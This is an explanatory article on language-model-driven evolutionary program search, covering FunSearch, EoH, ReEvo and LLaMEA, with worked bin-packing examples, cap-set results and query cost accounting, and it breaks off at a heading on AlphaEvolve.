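# Language models as generators of search algorithms: how evolutionary code search works and what its queries cost

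## How can a language model search for an algorithm?

Evolutionary program search uses a language model to design algorithms automatically. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of human text and code to continue whatever text it receives. The model writes a candidate program, and separate software runs the program and scores it. The better candidates go back into the model's input for the next attempt. This cycle repeats about a hundred times in some searches and about a million in others. The approach dates from 2022, and researchers have since applied it to simulated walking robots, packing rules and open problems in mathematics. Most of the resulting programs are heuristics, which are rules that find good solutions quickly but don't guarantee the best one. Researchers also use the approach to search for metaheuristics, which are general search procedures that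 apply to many optimisation problems.

### Online bin packing

Online bin packing is a common test problem in this field. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Loading containers and assigning computing jobs to machines in a data centre are both problems of this form.

Two simple rules are the most common in practice. First fit puts each item into the earliest-opened bin that has room for it. Best fit puts each item into the bin where the item leaves the least empty space. Both rules open a new bin only when the item fits nowhere else.

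Best fit can use more bins than necessary, even though it leaves the least space in the chosen bin at each step. Suppose that bins hold 100 units, two open bins have 40 and 60 units left, and items of 35, 40 and 25 arrive in that order. Best fit puts the 35 in the bin with 40 units left and the 40 in the other, so the 25 needs a new bin. All three items would have fit in the open bins if the 35 had gone in the bin with 60 units left.

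| Item | Space left under best fit | Space left if the 35 goes into the emptier bin |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 40 and 60 | 40 and 60 |
| 35 | 5 and 60 | 40 and 25 |
| 40 | 5 and 20 | 0 and 25 |
| 25 | 5 and 20, plus a third bin | 0 and 0 |

When the last item arrives, best fit has 25 units free, exactly the item's size, but they are split between two bins. Putting the 35-unit item in the emptier bin looks wasteful at the time but lets both bins fill completely.

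According to *Random-Order Models* (2020), a survey of algorithms whose inputs arrive in random order, best fit never uses more than about 1.7 times the optimal number of bins, and no smaller factor holds for every sequence. One bad sequence has n/2 items slightly smaller than half a bin, followed by n/2 items slightly larger than half. The optimal packing pairs one of each and uses n/2 bins. Best fit pairs the small items with each other and then needs a separate bin for every large one, so it uses 3n/4 bins.

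Shuffling the items fixes best fit's poor packing on that sequence, but not on every sequence. For example, three items of size 4 and four items of size 3 fit in two bins of capacity 12 if each bin holds only one size. A bin that mixes the sizes cannot be exactly full, so a single mixed bin forces a third. With larger numbers in the same pattern, a random order almost always produces a mixed bin. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) used this construction to raise the known worst case of best fit in random order from 1.3 to 1.5 times the optimum. A language-model search found the first version, which the researchers simplified by hand.

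On ordinary data the losses are smaller. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the paper that introduced the system FunSearch, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) measured best fit at 5.81% above a theoretical minimum on one standard set of test instances and 3.98% on another. A better rule could improve on best fit by only those few per cent.

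FunSearch found several rules that gain part of it. Many of them put an item in the tightest bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise in a roomier one, so that small unusable gaps don't build up. A crude version takes the tightest bin when at most 2 units would remain and the emptiest bin otherwise. It solves the example above, but it fails if the items are 35 and then 60, because the 35 goes into the only bin that could have held the 60. Best fit packs both. Which rule is better therefore depends on which items are likely to come, and the practical way to compare rules is to run them on many typical sequences.

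### The loop

That comparison is what the search automates. Its steps, for bin packing, are these:

1. A person writes the task description. It contains the evaluator (the program that runs a candidate and returns its score) and a starting program, which may be trivial. Often it also contains a program skeleton, fixed code with one part left for the model to write. In bin packing the skeleton handles the arriving items and the bins, and the open part is a small function that gives every bin a priority. The item goes to the bin with the highest priority. Best fit in this form is one line: the priority is minus the space that would remain.
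2. The search software picks one or more earlier programs and puts them into a prompt that asks for a better version.
3. The model writes a new program.
4. The evaluator runs it on a set of training instances, within limits on time and memory, and combines the results into one score, such as the average share of excess bins. Programs that crash, run too long or return invalid output drop out.
5. The software stores the program with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

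The vocabulary comes from evolutionary algorithms. The population is the set of scored programs from which the search picks parents. Selection favours programs with high scores but gives weaker ones some chance, so that the search does not concentrate on one early success. Mutation means asking the model for a variation on one parent. Crossover means showing it two or more parents, in the hope that the new program combines their ideas. The smallest version keeps a population of one. The baseline in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) works this way, showing the model the best program so far and replacing that program whenever a new one scores higher.

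In FunSearch and most similar systems, the model does not change during the search and retains nothing between calls, so all progress is stored in the population and reaches the model only through the prompt. The prompt may contain very little information about the goal. For example, Nikoleit and colleagues gave the model a program and asked for a similar one with a better score, but did not include the scoring function.

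A single mutation can change very little. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) gives an example in which the model is prompted to rephrase the formula (x0 * x1) + (1 - 0) using a given list of symbols, and it returns (x0 * x1) + 1. The new formula computes exactly the same values, so the step uses a model query but gives the search no new information.

### Genetic programming, and what a language model changes

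People were evolving programs long before language models existed. In genetic programming, a person chooses a set of building blocks, such as the item's size, the bin's free space, arithmetic operations and an if-statement. The computer assembles random programs from them, usually as trees in which each operation branches into its inputs. It scores the programs and breeds new ones from those that score better. Mutation replaces a random branch with a new random one. Crossover replaces a branch of one parent with a branch of another.

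Designers have to prepare these operators carefully. Randomly editing the raw characters of a program would be hopeless because there are too many possible edits. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) describes how designers therefore restrict mutation to larger blocks, such as whole if-statements. They also have to make every block compatible with every other, for example by redefining division so that dividing by zero returns 1. Each new problem needs a new set of blocks, and a poor choice can prevent the search from finding good programs.

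The method works on bin packing. In *Evolving bin packing heuristics with genetic programming*, Burke, Hyde and Kendall (2006) evolved a rule from simple parts that decides, bin by bin, whether to place the current item. Their best programs behaved like first fit, a good rule designed by people. Later work, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues review, matched best fit and in one case beat it by giving the rule a memory of earlier items.

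A language model replaces hand-written mutation rules with patterns learned from human code. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Evolution through Large Models*. They took a short function that computes the parity of four bits (whether their sum is odd), planted up to five bugs in it (four misnamed variables and a remainder taken modulo three instead of two), and measured how often a single mutation fixed them all. Random genetic-programming mutation succeeded exponentially less often as the number of bugs grew, and with all five it produced no correct program in 100,000 trials. A small model of 300 million parameters, trained on changes that programmers submitted to GitHub, could fix all five in one step.

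The test suits the model well because programmers correct misnamed variables all the time and parity is a textbook function. Discovering an unknown algorithm is a different task, but the experiment does isolate the model's advantage, which is that it can make several changes that only work together, while a random operator has to hit on all of them by chance.

The same habits also reduce variety. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed the scoring and let models mutate a program 300 times in a row, accepting every valid result. The programs were written in a small artificial language and steered an agent on a grid. Across 150 chains, with 50 different wordings of the instruction, the median chain visited only about 10 distinct program structures, compared with about 143 for random branch replacement. Some chains alternated between two programs for most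 of their length.

The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. An instruction to include "exploratory modifications" kept one model producing new structures at about the rate of random mutation, while similar-looking instructions could produce very different results. The choice of model also mattered, and versions that reason at length before answering repeated themselves less. These results come from one toy language and don't show whether the extra structures that random mutation produced were any good, though most were probably useless. But the results suggest that a search cannot rely on the model alone to keep producing new structures, which helps explain why so many systems add mechanisms to keep the population diverse.

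### What the method requires

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch works best with an efficient evaluator, a score that measures the size of an improvement, and a skeleton with an isolated part to evolve. The skeleton is a convenience, and later systems evolve entire files, but the other two conditions are harder to do without.

A candidate's speed matters because the search scores each one by running it. Zhang and colleagues allowed 10,000 evaluations per search and at most 20 seconds for each bin packing heuristic, or about 56 hours on a single evaluator in the worst case. At an hour per candidate, the same search would take more than a year unless it ran on many machines in parallel.

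The score must reflect partial progress because selection relies on it alone. If every candidate either passes or fails, and all of them fail, the population contains no better parents. Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave theorem proving as an example of a poor match, since it is unclear how to score half a proof. Satisfying as many clauses as possible in a logical formula is a good match, because the evaluator can count the clauses. Bin packing lies in between. On the three-item example above, a rule uses either two bins or three, and most changes to the rule would not affect that number. Zhang and colleagues scored candidates on 20 sequences of 250 items each, where a slightly better rule can get a slightly better score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, after trying AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor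 to FunSearch, on 67 mathematical problems. It did well on problems with smooth scores that a search can improve step by step, and sometimes struggled on others.

A fast evaluator can also favor conventional search over a language model. Calling a language model takes far more computation than making a small random change to a list of numbers, so when scoring is nearly free, conventional search can try millions of candidates with the computation needed to generate a few programs. Nikoleit and colleagues used both methods to look for sequences on which best fit performs badly. They reached similar ratios, 1.478 with conventional local search and 1.497 with FunSearch. Local search returned thirteen unrelated decimals, while the program from FunSearch repeated a few sizes many times, a pattern the researchers used to prove a ratio of 1.5.

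### The units of cost

Papers use several easily confused units to measure the resources a search consumes. A query is one call to the language model. A proposal is one candidate program, and it may take more than one query. For example, *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) also counts calls that recover from a failed program and calls that write guidance for later prompts. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. An evaluation is one scoring of a candidate on all training instances. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) also counts evaluations that crash or time out, which is sensible because they use computing time too.

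A run is one complete, independent search; many papers call it a seed. Because both the model's output and the selection are random, runs with identical settings end in different places. On FunSearch's hardest mathematical task, only four of 140 runs found the record construction, so the cost of that result includes all 140 runs. For this reason, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) treats a search budget as the number of runs multiplied by the number of iterations per run.

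The money cost of a search is then

C = Q × c_q + E × c_e

where Q is the number of queries, c_q the average price of a query, E the number of evaluations and c_e the average price of an evaluation. The price of one query is its input tokens times the input price plus its output tokens times the output price, and output usually costs several times more per token.

To illustrate the identity with invented numbers, suppose each query uses 3,000 input tokens at $2 per million and 2,000 output tokens at $10 per million. A query then costs 2.6 cents, and 10,000 queries cost $260. If each program runs for 20 seconds on a processor that rents for 5 cents an hour, 10,000 evaluations add less than $3, so queries make up about 99% of the total cost. If each evaluation instead requires an hour of training a neural network on a chip that costs $2 an hour, the evaluations cost $20,000 and queries make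 up about 1% of the total.

The two terms also rise and fall together. Georgiev and colleagues point out that when every evaluation has the same time limit, total evaluator time is proportional to the number of model calls. If a search makes r evaluations per query, the identity becomes C = Q × (c_q + r × c_e), so each query avoided also avoids r evaluations. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) uses the same link when it limits both the money spent on the model and the number of calls, with the limit on calls standing in for the cost of evaluation.

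The weak point of the identity is c_q, which is an average over calls that differ widely in cost. Each proposal costs more when a search strategy puts long histories into the prompt or lets the model reason for longer. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) therefore argues against comparing strategies by their number of proposals. Token prices vary as well. For one of the models in *AgenticEvolve*, input that the provider has stored from an earlier call costs a fiftieth of the normal rate.

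The formula leaves out people's time, which can be the largest item. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a mathematical problem for AlphaEvolve. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the same system, spent many months finding out which constraints and scoring schemes would lead it to valid solutions. Mathematical problems often have a clear quantity to maximise, which probably explains much of the difference.

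## How do FunSearch, EoH and LLaMEA work?

FunSearch, EoH (Evolution of Heuristics) and LLaMEA appeared between late 2023 and mid-2024, and much of the later work builds on one of them. All three run the loop described above. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, evolves one short function inside human-written code. EoH, from City University of Hong Kong and Huawei, evolves such a function together with a written description of the idea behind it. LLaMEA, from Leiden University, evolves complete optimisation algorithms.

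### FunSearch's prompt and selection rule

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote FunSearch's skeletons as greedy algorithms, which build a solution one step at a time and always take the allowed step with the highest priority. FunSearch evolves the function that computes this priority. The function can start out as a constant.

FunSearch prompts its language model with unfinished code. It takes two programs from the population and prints them in order of score, the weaker one as priority_v0 and the stronger one as priority_v1. The prompt then gives the opening line of a function called priority_v2, and the model writes its body. Two programs in the prompt worked better than one, and further programs added little. The model, Codey, is a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues preferred a fast model to a better but slower one because the search needs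 about a million samples.

FunSearch splits the population into islands, each of which starts from the user's program and evolves separately. To build a prompt, it picks an island at random and takes both parents from it, and the new programs join the same island. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each one from the best program on a randomly chosen surviving island. It does this because a population can settle on a family of programs that no small change improves. The resets also delete anything unusual on the emptied islands.

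Within an island, FunSearch groups programs into clusters by signature, the list of a program's scores on each input. On the cap set problem, described below, the inputs are dimensions. A program that produces sets of 9, 20 and 45 vectors in dimensions 3, 4 and 5 shares a cluster only with programs that produce the same sizes. Programs with the same signature often do the same thing in different code. FunSearch chooses a cluster first and then a program within it, so having many copies of an idea in a cluster doesn't make that idea more likely to be selected.

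The probability of choosing cluster i is

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the cluster's score, for example the mean of the scores in its signature. T is a temperature that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If one cluster scores 1 point more than another, FunSearch picks it about 2.7 times as often at T = 1 and about 22,000 times as often at T = 0.1. The temperature falls as the island fills up:

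T = T₀ × (1 − (n mod N) / N)

Here n is the number of programs on the island, and T₀ and N are constants. When the island is almost empty, the temperature T is close to T₀ and weaker clusters have a reasonable chance of being chosen. As n approaches N, T approaches zero and nearly all choices go to the best cluster. At n = N, T jumps back to T₀, so selection alternates between loose and strict phases. A newly reset island holds one program, so it starts in a loose phase. Within the chosen cluster, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

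### The cap set problem

FunSearch's main mathematical results concern cap sets. A cap set is a collection of vectors of length n, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors sum to zero. The vectors are added entry by entry modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0. Geometrically, no three of them lie on a line. For n = 2 there are nine vectors, and the largest cap sets contain four of them, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

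The 2ⁿ vectors of length n that contain only 0s and 1s always form a cap set. Three such entries sum to 0 modulo 3 only if they are equal, so three of these vectors that sum to zero must be identical. Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to dimension 6, where it is 112, compared with 2⁶ = 64 for this construction.

Dimension 8 has 3⁸ = 6,561 vectors, far too many to search all subsets. FunSearch's skeleton goes through the vectors in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line with two vectors already in the set. The priority function takes a vector and returns a number, so each program sets the order in which the skeleton tries the vectors. Four of the 140 runs found an order that leads to a cap set of 512 vectors. The previous record was 496, according to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024).

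Romera-Paredes and colleagues could read the result because it is a short program. A vector's priority depends on whether the same entry appears at position i from the front and from the back. They simplified the program by hand into an explicit construction, which shares some properties with the Hill cap, the optimal set in dimension 6.

As of November 2026, 512 vectors was still the record in dimension 8. Holden (2026), in *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹*, found a cap set of 1,104 vectors in dimension 9, where the record had been 1,082. It has three parallel layers of 512, 80 and 512 vectors, and a linear change of coordinates turns FunSearch's set into either outer layer. Holden derived it from a 236-vector set named after Calderbank and Fishburn, so FunSearch's set is closely related to a construction that mathematicians already had.

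A related problem is to find how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. If c_n is the size of the largest one in dimension n, the capacity is C = sup c_n^(1/n), the growth factor per dimension. Mathematicians have proved that C is at most 2.756. Any cap set gives a lower bound, but a record set does not necessarily give a good one. The 512 vectors in dimension 8 give 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181, less than the 112^(1/6) ≈ 2.196 given by a cap set of 112 vectors in dimension 6.

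Better bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. An admissible set consists of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2. All its vectors have the same number of non-zero entries, but no two have them in exactly the same positions. Any three vectors must also have some coordinate at which their values are {0, 1, 2}, {0, 0, 1} or {0, 0, 2}.

FunSearch evolved a priority function for adding vectors to an admissible set, much as it had for cap sets. With 12 coordinates, 7 of them non-zero, 60% of the runs found a set of the largest possible size, which raised the bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then noticed that the program treats the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within any group leaves the set unchanged. They restricted the next searches to sets with this kind of symmetry,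 which made the search space small enough to handle 15 and 24 coordinates.

| Lower bound on C | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2173 | 2004 | Edel, with a general construction |
| 2.2180 | 2023 | Tyrrell, with a solver for logical formulas |
| 2.2184 | 2023 | FunSearch, 12 coordinates |
| 2.2194 | 2023 | FunSearch, 15 coordinates, symmetric sets only |
| 2.2202 | 2023 | FunSearch, 24 coordinates, symmetric sets only |
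| 2.2203 | 2025 | X-evolve, 27 coordinates |

Most of FunSearch's gain therefore came after people had found a pattern in its output and changed the search. The gain is small but compounds with the dimension. Raising the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202 makes the guaranteed size of a cap set about 10% larger for every 100 dimensions. The lower bound is still far from the upper bound of 2.756. The last row of the table comes from *X-evolve* (2025), which describes a later system that also evolves programs with a language model. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) cites a further bound that Naslund announced in September 2026.

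In these problems the program is useful mainly because it produces one good object and gives clues to that object's structure. It doesn't need to work on other instances, and often fails to. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), which uses FunSearch on a problem about permutations, reports that programs evolved for fixed instances tend to generalise poorly.

### The bin packing rules

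A bin packing rule has to work on item sequences outside the training set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues started FunSearch from best fit and tested the resulting rules on two kinds of data. One kind, the Weibull instances, has bins that hold 100 units and item sizes that follow a bell-like curve with a mean of about 40. On sequences of 5,000 such items, FunSearch's rule used 0.68% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.98% for best fit and 4.23% for first fit.

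The gap between FunSearch's rule and best fit widens on longer sequences. FunSearch's excess falls to 0.32% at 10,000 items and 0.03% at 100,000, while best fit's stays close to 4%. A sequence of 5,000 items needs about 2,000 bins, and FunSearch's rule uses about 14 extra. It uses about 13 extra at 10,000 items and about 12 at 100,000. Since this number hardly depends on the length, the extra bins probably come mostly from bins that are still part-full when the items run out. Best fit uses about 80 extra bins at 5,000 items and about 1,500 at 100,000.

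The advantage is smaller on the other dataset, the OR-Library benchmark. On the shortest sequences, the rule FunSearch evolved for this benchmark used 5.30% extra bins, compared with 5.81% for best fit. On the longest, it used 2.47%, compared with 4.94%. FunSearch had trained this rule only on sequences of the shortest length.

One of the evolved rules is a ladder of if-statements that assigns a priority according to the space left over, with steps at 3, 5, 7, 9 and 12 units and beyond, as the code in *Beyond the Hype* (2025) shows. It is easy to follow, and it carries out the strategy described earlier of accepting a very tight fit and otherwise leaving a larger gap. The rule for the Weibull items is harder to read. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, the paper that introduced EoH, reprint its code. For an item of size x and a bin with b units left, it computes

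s = (b − M)² / x + b² / x² + b² / x³

where M is the most space left in any bin. The bin's score is +s if the item fills it exactly and −s if the item leaves a gap. Suppose that the item has size 45 and that the list includes unopened bins, so M = 100. A bin with exactly 45 units left scores +68. An unopened bin scores −5, a bin with 70 units left scores −22, and a bin with 47 units left scores −64. An exact fit comes first, and a near miss that strands two units comes last, although best fit would choose it over every bin but the exact one.

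The code then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Suppose that no bin fits exactly and that the list begins with the 47-unit bin, then the 70-unit bin, then the unopened ones. The final scores are −64, +41, +17 and zeros, so the item goes into the bin with 70 units left. If the first two bins change places, the first unopened bin gets +58 and the rule opens it. The order of the list is irrelevant to the problem, and it is not obvious why this step should help. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, which is fair for the ladder but less so for this rule.

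### EoH

Liu and colleagues developed EoH independently of FunSearch, aiming to use thousands of queries instead of a million. Each heuristic in its population has a "thought" (a description of a few sentences), a Python function that implements it, and a score. The model writes the thought before the code, to copy the way people design heuristics by starting with an idea and then working out the details.

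An EoH prompt, unlike FunSearch's, is a written request. It states the task, gives an instruction, fixes the names of the function and its inputs, and adds notes such as a ban on random numbers. The parents follow, each with its description and its code. The instruction depends on which of five operators the software is using:

- E1 presents several parents (five in the experiments) and asks for a heuristic that differs from them as much as possible.
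- E2 also presents five parents. The model first has to name the idea they share, and then design a heuristic that builds on this idea but otherwise differs from them.
- M1 presents one parent and asks for a modified version that performs better.
- M2 presents one parent and asks for different parameter values, with no new design.
- M3 presents one parent and asks the model to find redundant parts and simplify the code.

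EoH chooses parents by rank. In a population of N heuristics, the one at rank r is chosen with probability proportional to 1 / (r + N). For N = 20, the weights run from 1/21 for the best heuristic to 1/40 for the worst, so the best is less than twice as likely to become a parent as the worst. Survival is much stricter. Each generation runs every operator N times, which gives up to 5N new heuristics, and only the best N of the new and existing heuristics remain. EoH has no islands or clusters, so variety depends mainly on the operators, especially E1.

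In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues ran EoH on three problems, using GPT-3.5 for 20 generations. For online bin packing they used a population of 20, or about 2,000 queries, and trained on five Weibull sequences of 5,000 items with bins of 100 units. They then compared the best rule with FunSearch's published one on new sequences, so FunSearch's figure for 5,000 items differs slightly from the 0.68% above.

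| Items and bin capacity | Best fit | FunSearch | EoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 100 units | 4.87% | 3.78% | 2.24% |
| 5,000 items, 100 units | 4.08% | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| 10,000 items, 100 units | 4.09% | 0.33% | 0.61% |
| 1,000 items, 500 units | 4.50% | 6.75% | 2.13% |
| 5,000 items, 500 units | 3.91% | 1.47% | 0.78% |
| 10,000 items, 500 units | 3.95% | 0.74% | 0.61% |

The two rules perform equally well on the kind of sequence used for training. FunSearch's rule is better on longer sequences with the same bins, and EoH's is better on short sequences and with larger bins, where FunSearch's can do worse than best fit. When Liu and colleagues put FunSearch's rule into EoH's starting population, the average excess over three runs fell from 0.66% to 0.55%, so the search could improve a good rule it had not found.

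EoH's winning rule looks complicated but has a simple meaning. If d = b − x is the space left over, the score is

b / (eᵈ × (eᵈ + 0.7)) + (x / b) × √d + 0.3

with 0.8 in place of 0.3 when d is more than three times the item's size. The first term is large only when d is 0 or 1. The second term is largest when d = x, which means that the gap is as big as the item that has just gone in. So the rule fills a bin to within one unit if it can, and otherwise tries to leave room for another item of about the same size. This is the same strategy as in FunSearch's rules, but here the order of the bins doesn't matter. The model's own description of the rule mentions a utilisation ratio, a "dynamic adjustment" and an exponentially decaying factor. It lists the parts of the formula without explaining the strategy.

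The descriptions seem to help the search anyway. On Weibull sequences of 5,000 items, the full system reached an average excess of 0.66%, compared with 2.57% for a version that evolved only code and 2.13% for a version whose prompts contained only descriptions. The averages cover only three runs each, on one problem and with one model, but the worst run of the full system (0.68%) was better than the best run of either reduced version (1.25% and 1.00%).

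The second problem was the travelling salesman problem, in which the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. EoH used a method called guided local search, which improves a tour by small changes until none of them helps, then alters the distances it works with so that the search moves away from that tour. EoH evolved the function that alters the distances. After training on 64 random sets of 100 cities, the best version found the best-known tour on three of six standard test cases, and its tours were at most 0.42% longer on the others. Tours from Google's general solver OR-Tools, given 60 seconds per case, were between 0.01% and 2.57% longer than the best known.

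The third problem was flow shop scheduling, in which every job must pass through the same sequence of machines and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. EoH evolved a similar function for another guided local search. The resulting schedules were 0.1% to 0.6% longer than the reference values, compared with 1.9% to 5.1% for NEHFF, a strong hand-designed rule.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the advantage of the evolved functions. NEHFF builds a schedule in one pass, whereas EoH's function had up to 1,000 rounds of local search or 60 seconds, so part of the gain comes from the local search itself. *ReEvo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a fairer test, comparing EoH's function with a hand-designed guided local search on random travelling salesman instances. EoH's version was slightly better on 20 and 50 cities. On 200 cities, its tours were 0.34% longer than optimal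 after about 17 seconds per instance, while the hand-designed method's were 0.28% longer after 2.5 seconds.

Ye and colleagues introduced ReEvo, which adds written reflections to this kind of search. It pairs parents at random but requires their scores to differ. In a separate query, the model compares the two programs and writes a hint about why one did better, which goes into the crossover prompt. Another query condenses the accumulated hints into a running summary, which guides several mutations of the best program so far. With a budget of 100 evaluations, ReEvo did better than EoH on five optimisation problems. It is less clear how much the reflections contributed. When the prompts hid the nature of the problem, the average tour length was 8.96 with the full system and 9.05 without the pairwise hints, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 in both cases. Ye and colleagues also warn that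 a large number of evaluations could hide any effect of the reflections. *MuEvo* (2026) describes a later system that keeps the reflections and evolves several heuristics of one solver together.

### LLaMEA's complete algorithms

FunSearch, EoH and ReEvo each evolve one component of an existing solver. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A2DEPT*, point out that the results then depend on the solver, and a rule evolved inside one solver can fail inside another. Van Stein and Bäck (2025), in *LLaMEA*, avoided this problem by asking the language model for the whole algorithm, written as a Python class with its own settings and functions.

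Their task is continuous black-box optimisation, which means finding the lowest point of a function of several real variables when the algorithm can only compute the function's value at points it chooses, up to a fixed number of times. Tuning a machine by trial and error is a problem of this kind. Many metaheuristics exist for such problems, so a generated algorithm faces strong competition.

LLaMEA's first prompt describes the task and includes a short example program. Van Stein and Bäck found that an example greatly reduced the number of crashes but could also steer the model towards similar algorithms, so they chose plain random search as the example. Every later prompt contains the task, the names and average scores of all earlier algorithms, and the complete code of one parent with its score. It ends with the instruction "Either refine or redesign to improve the algorithm." The list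 of names is meant to keep the model from writing the same algorithm twice, and it uses far fewer tokens than a list of programs.

LLaMEA generates one child from one parent at a time. The parent is always the best algorithm so far in one variant and always the newest in the other, even if it is worse. *In-the-loop Hyper-Parameter Optimization for LLM-Based Automated Design of Heuristics* (2024) argues that the first variant is competitive on small budgets and easy to analyse, and adds a separate tuner for the numerical settings.

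If a program crashes, LLaMEA gives it a score of zero and stores the error message. When that program is the parent, the next prompt includes the message so that the model can fix the error. These repairs matter more in LLaMEA than in FunSearch because a complete algorithm can fail in more places. In van Stein and Bäck's experiments, 843 of 4,500 generated algorithms (18.7%) failed to run. Chen and colleagues found that the share of programs that fail to run rises as the model controls more of the solver.

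The evaluator uses the black-box optimisation benchmark (BBOB), a standard collection of 24 test functions in five groups:

- functions whose variables an algorithm can optimise one at a time
- functions that are moderately steeper in some directions than in others
- functions with a single valley that is very much steeper in some directions
- functions with many local minima that follow a clear overall trend
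- functions with many local minima and little overall trend

Random transformations such as shifts turn each function into many instances. Van Stein and Bäck tested each generated algorithm on three instances of each function in five dimensions, with three runs per instance and 10,000 function values per run. Evaluating one candidate therefore takes 216 runs and 2.16 million function values.

The score is the area over the convergence curve (AOCC), which rewards algorithms that get close to the minimum early as well as those that get very close in the end. For a single run it is

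AOCC = (1 / B) × Σ_i [1 − (y_i − lb) / (ub − lb)]

where B is the budget of 10,000 and the sum runs over all function values computed. The number y_i is the base-10 logarithm of the distance between the best value found after i steps and the true minimum. The limits are lb = −8 and ub = 2, and the formula replaces any y_i outside them by the nearest limit. An algorithm that is 0.001 from the minimum throughout the run has y_i = −3 and scores 0.5. One that makes no progress during the first half and then lands on the minimum also scores 0.5. A candidate's final score is the average over all functions, instances and runs.

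Van Stein and Bäck ran five searches for each combination of model and selection variant, and each search generated 100 algorithms. GPT-4 with the best algorithm as parent gave the best results, but GPT-4o did worse with the best algorithm as parent than with the newest. Splitting the feedback into separate scores for the five groups of functions never improved the results, which is surprising, since a human designer could use those scores to find weaknesses. The model made larger changes early in a search and smaller ones later, although the prompt did not include the number of remaining steps.

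With GPT-4 and 100 programs per search, LLaMEA found better algorithms than EoH. EoH was at a disadvantage because it is designed to produce single functions and cannot repair a program that crashes. Both did better than asking for 100 algorithms without feedback.

Van Stein and Bäck then ran the best generated algorithms on five instances and 25 runs per function. They compared them with two established metaheuristics. The first, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), samples points from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps moving and reshaping it towards the better ones. The second, differential evolution, keeps a population of points and makes new ones by adding the difference between two points to a third. They also included a version of CMA-ES that was the best of more than 52,000 variants of the two methods on this benchmark. The preprint of the same work, *LLaMEA*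 (2024), lists the scores in five dimensions, on a measure closely related to the AOCC:

| Algorithm | Score in five dimensions |
|---|---|
| CMA-ES, best of more than 52,000 variants | 0.742 |
| Best LLaMEA algorithm | 0.733 |
| CMA-ES, standard settings | 0.703 |
| Differential evolution | 0.628 |

If the scores are AOCC values, the generated algorithm's lead of 0.03 over standard CMA-ES corresponds to 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, which means it was about twice as close to the minimum on average over a run. No other generated algorithm beat CMA-ES on this measure, though several others beat differential evolution.

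The winner's name is ERADS_QuantumFluxUltraRefined, and its code has nothing to do with quantum physics. It is a form of differential evolution that resembles a published variant called JADE. It computes a new point as

v = x₁ + F × [(x_best − x₁) + (x₂ − x₃) + 0.3 × m]

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are random members of the population and x_best is the best one. F is a step size that rises from 0.55 to 0.85 during the run. The new part, as far as van Stein and Bäck know, is m, a running average of recent successful steps, which pushes the search further in directions that have already worked. Most of the other good algorithms were also variants of differential evolution or mixtures of it with CMA-ES. This may reflect what the model knows best, or simply what works on these functions.

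ERADS lost this advantage in 10 and 20 dimensions, where it did poorly. Two other generated algorithms beat the specially selected CMA-ES for the first 2,000 function evaluations, but by 10,000 standard CMA-ES was clearly ahead of all of them, including the specially selected version. Specialising in five dimensions therefore hurt the conventional method too. Van Stein and Bäck say that they aimed at an algorithm for one specific setting. Even within that setting, the final comparison used the same 24 functions as the search, so it doesn't show how ERADS would do on unfamiliar ones.

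LLaMEA's prompts also give the model the most information about results. They include numerical scores and error messages, while FunSearch's prompts show only which of two programs scored higher.

| System | What it evolves | How it selects | What feedback reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One priority function inside a fixed skeleton | Random island, then a cluster by score with a falling temperature, then a short program; half the islands restart every four hours | Two programs in order of score |
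| EoH | One function and a written description of its idea | Parents by rank; the best N heuristics survive each generation | One or five parents with descriptions and code |
| ReEvo | One function | Random pairs with different scores for crossover; the best program for mutation | Parents, which of them did better, and written hints |
| LLaMEA | A complete algorithm as a Python class | One parent, either the best so far or the newest | The parent's code, score and any error message, plus the names and scores of all earlier algorithms |

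## What do AlphaEvolve and coding agents change in the loop?

In FunSearch, EoH and LLaMEA, the model writes each candidate in a single reply, without running it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, works the same way but allows longer programs, fuller prompts, stronger models and slower evaluations. Several systems from 2026 replace the single reply with a coding agent, a language model that takes many actions, such as opening files, running programs and reading the output, before it submits a candidate.

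### How AlphaEvolve works

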